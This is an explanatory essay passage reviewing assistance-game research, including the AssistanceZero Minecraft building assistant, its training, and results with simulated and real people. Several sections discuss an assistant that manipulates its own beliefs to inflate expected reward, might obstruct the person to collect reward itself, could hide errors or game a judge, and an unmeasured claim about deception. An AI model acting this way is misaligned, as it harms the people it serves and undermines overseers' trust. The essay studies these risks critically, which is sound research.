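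Someone building an L alone would be indifferent between the two moves. With the robot watching, she prefers the top, because a block there leaves no doubt that she wants the L. A block at the side therefore means she wants the alternative, and the robot can act on that immediately.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible, meaning that the person can convey any goal and achieve it, whatever the robot believed at the start. Their definition doesn't cover accepting shutdown, because this model has no off switch.

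The method is exact for action-separable games, in which each goal has its own signalling moves that fit no other goal and the human loses no reward by signalling. The office-supplies game doesn't qualify, because it has more values of θ than actions and the human gives up a little reward to signal. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals, so the method is efficient for a few shapes but impractical for every possible house.

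The more responsive robot gives people control over the result, but only if they know to choose their moves as signals. If someone who wants the L builds as if alone, she will put the block at the side half the time, and the robot will complete the wrong shape. With the prior of 0.3, if everyone builds this way, the robot is right $0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{1}{2} = 65\%$ of the time. The simple robot, which always builds the L, is right 70% of the time.

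### How AssistanceZero works

The building game of Laidlaw and colleagues is far too large for these exact methods. The person and the assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal θ, which only the person can see, is a house from a collection that people built in an earlier study. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20. Both players earn 1 for an action that brings the grid closer to the goal and lose 1 for one that takes it further away.

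Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from its rewards. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong. The shared reward also varied with what the person did, so it was hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

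- how promising each assistant action looks;
- how much reward to expect from here on;
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next.

The search uses these outputs to imagine what could follow. It picks a promising assistant action, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, and works out the resulting grid. The network then reads the imagined history $h'$ and produces a new prediction of the goal. The search estimates the reward for that step by averaging over this prediction:

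$$\hat{R} = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)\; \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

The search continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, adds the network's estimate of later reward, and uses the total to revise the value of the earlier actions. During training, it does this 100 times before each move.

Averaging over $10^{400}$ houses is possible because the reward is a sum over separate blocks. The network makes only 1,100 small predictions, one for each location, instead of listing whole houses. A person's values would be much harder to break down this way.

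### What the approximation puts at risk

The cake-or-death proof uses the same probabilities to predict the person's actions and to interpret them. AssistanceZero has separate outputs for these two tasks, and nothing guarantees that they are consistent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to the person wanting a wall of ten blocks. It considers placing a trial block to see whether she removes it, and the network predicts an 80% chance that she will leave it. If she leaves it, the probability of the wall rises to 0.7, and if she removes it, the probability falls to 0. The average is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, so the trial block appears to make the wall more likely. A consistent network would raise the probability only to 0.625 when she leaves the block, which keeps the average at 0.5.

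Leaving aside the trial block's own score, a consistent assistant would value the test at $0.8 \times 10 \times (2 \times 0.625 - 1) = 2$. This one values it at $0.8 \times 10 \times (2 \times 0.7 - 1) = 3.2$. If the test uses up time worth 2.5, the assistant will run it when it shouldn't. The search has selected a test that, on average, moves the assistant's beliefs in a direction that raises its expected score, which Bayes' rule would not allow.

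Training helps reduce such errors because the designers know the true goal in every practice game and train the network to predict it. If the search exploits a bad prediction, the resulting game becomes training data that can correct the prediction. The estimator in Shah's two-part design uses a fixed rule, so it is never corrected this way. But AssistanceZero's training covers only simulated people and the houses in the collection, and it ends before the assistant works with real people.

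Laidlaw and colleagues found that the network's goal predictions fitted the most recent houses too closely, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the predictions the network had made when it first played each game. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, although the margins of error overlap.

An approximation can also change the goal. To help PPO learn, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. They trained AssistanceZero with the shared reward.

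### Simulated people

The assistant needs a human model to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, and one of these approximated a Boltzmann-rational person. Three learned to copy real people from 18 recorded games by five participants. An experienced player assisted the participant in half of those games. The other three used a method called piKL, which combines this copying with a search for actions that earn more reward.

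The reward-maximising models built much too quickly, finishing 99% or more of the house within ten minutes, while real people finished 80% in that time. The copying models predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and these models finished only 30% to 41%. The combined models predicted actions almost as well and finished 66% to 75%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all eight. Most assistants still helped when tested with a different model from the one used in training. Those trained with reward-maximising models did worst overall, and those trained with the combined models did best. In Skalse and Abate's theory, the Boltzmann model tolerated the widest range of errors, but that result concerns inferring a reward from unlimited data. In Minecraft, the assistant had to infer a house from a few actions and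 cooperate with the person while she built it.

### Results with simulated and real people

The main comparisons each used 1,000 games with houses the assistant had not seen in training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict human actions without seeing the goal, much as a coding tool predicts the next line. Fine-tuning then trains the same network to copy an expert human assistant.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
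|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Copying only | best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Copying only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Copying and search | none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Copying and search | pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copying and search | pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Copying and search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

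In a separate study, sixteen people each did a practice round and then built the same house four times in a varied order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the averages were 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would often break the remaining wrong ones.

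This is good evidence that an approximate solution can be useful. The comparison with today's training methods is weaker. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine recorded games with an expert, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings. They also didn't test RLHF, partly because a rater can hardly judge a single action, such as a step to the left, on its own.

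### The claim about deception

Laidlaw and colleagues state that assistance games "remove incentives for deception", but elsewhere in the paper they say only that assistance games could do so. They did not measure deception or manipulation in any of their experiments. In the tests with different human models, they measured how much of the house got built and how much work the person had to do.

The game also gives an assistant few opportunities to deceive. Both players see the whole grid and each other's actions, and they can't exchange messages, so the assistant has no private information and can't hide a failed block the way a coding assistant might hide an error message. Good behaviour here is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour where the assistant controls what the person sees, as in Emmons and colleagues' examples.

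In training, the assistant loses a point for a wrong block even if the simulated person is pleased with it. But the reward depends only on blocks, so standing in her way doesn't directly lower it.

The abandoned PPO variant suggests a way to test whether the shared reward removes the incentive to obstruct. Researchers could train one assistant on the shared reward and another on the reward from its own blocks alone, then count how often each obstructs the person. If the shared reward does remove the incentive, only the second assistant should learn to obstruct. The existing PPO results can't answer this question, because even the best version built only 7% of the house and was barely active enough to get in the way.

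### From blocks to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose using assistance games in place of RLHF to train language models. The chat messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model would play the person, who knows the task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, some of them hidden from the simulated person.

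An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear. It would gain nothing by persuading the simulated person that broken code worked, since the hidden tests would still fail. Wen and colleagues' programming model misled people much less often when they trained it on actual correctness, which supports this part of the plan. For tasks without tests, though, the judge is another fixed scoring rule, and the assistant could learn to write answers that the judge scores too highly.

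Rohin Shah gave a more basic reason for doubt in forum comments from the early 2020s. He called assistance games a great framework but said he didn't work on them because he expected advanced AI to come from deep learning at ever larger scale. Deep learning searches for a program that scores well in training, and that program then acts in the world. For the safety arguments to apply, the program would have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. But training only constrains its behaviour on the training examples, and many programs could produce that behaviour, only some of which would reason like an assistant. Shah said he would be keener on the approach if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

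He also thought there were no great techniques for handling explicit probabilities over complicated rewards, and he expected advanced AI to arrive before such techniques did. AssistanceZero partly answers this, since it maintains useful probabilities over an enormous set of goals. But it depends on a reward that splits neatly into blocks and designers who can supply the true goal in every practice game.

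It does less to answer Shah's main objection. AssistanceZero explicitly searches and predicts the goal, so it is closer to the kind of system he would have liked to see. Yet when Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off after training and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. By then the skill was in the learned network, and we can't tell from its performance alone whether the network chooses actions by weighing possible goals or by following habits that worked in training.

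A language model trained according to their plan would raise the same question on a larger scale. If most training tasks became clear after two questions, a model that always asked two questions would score about as well as one that asked until it was sure. Researchers could distinguish the two models by changing how much the first answer reveals. A model that tracks its uncertainty should stop after one question if the answer makes the task clear, and keep asking if the task is still unclear after two.
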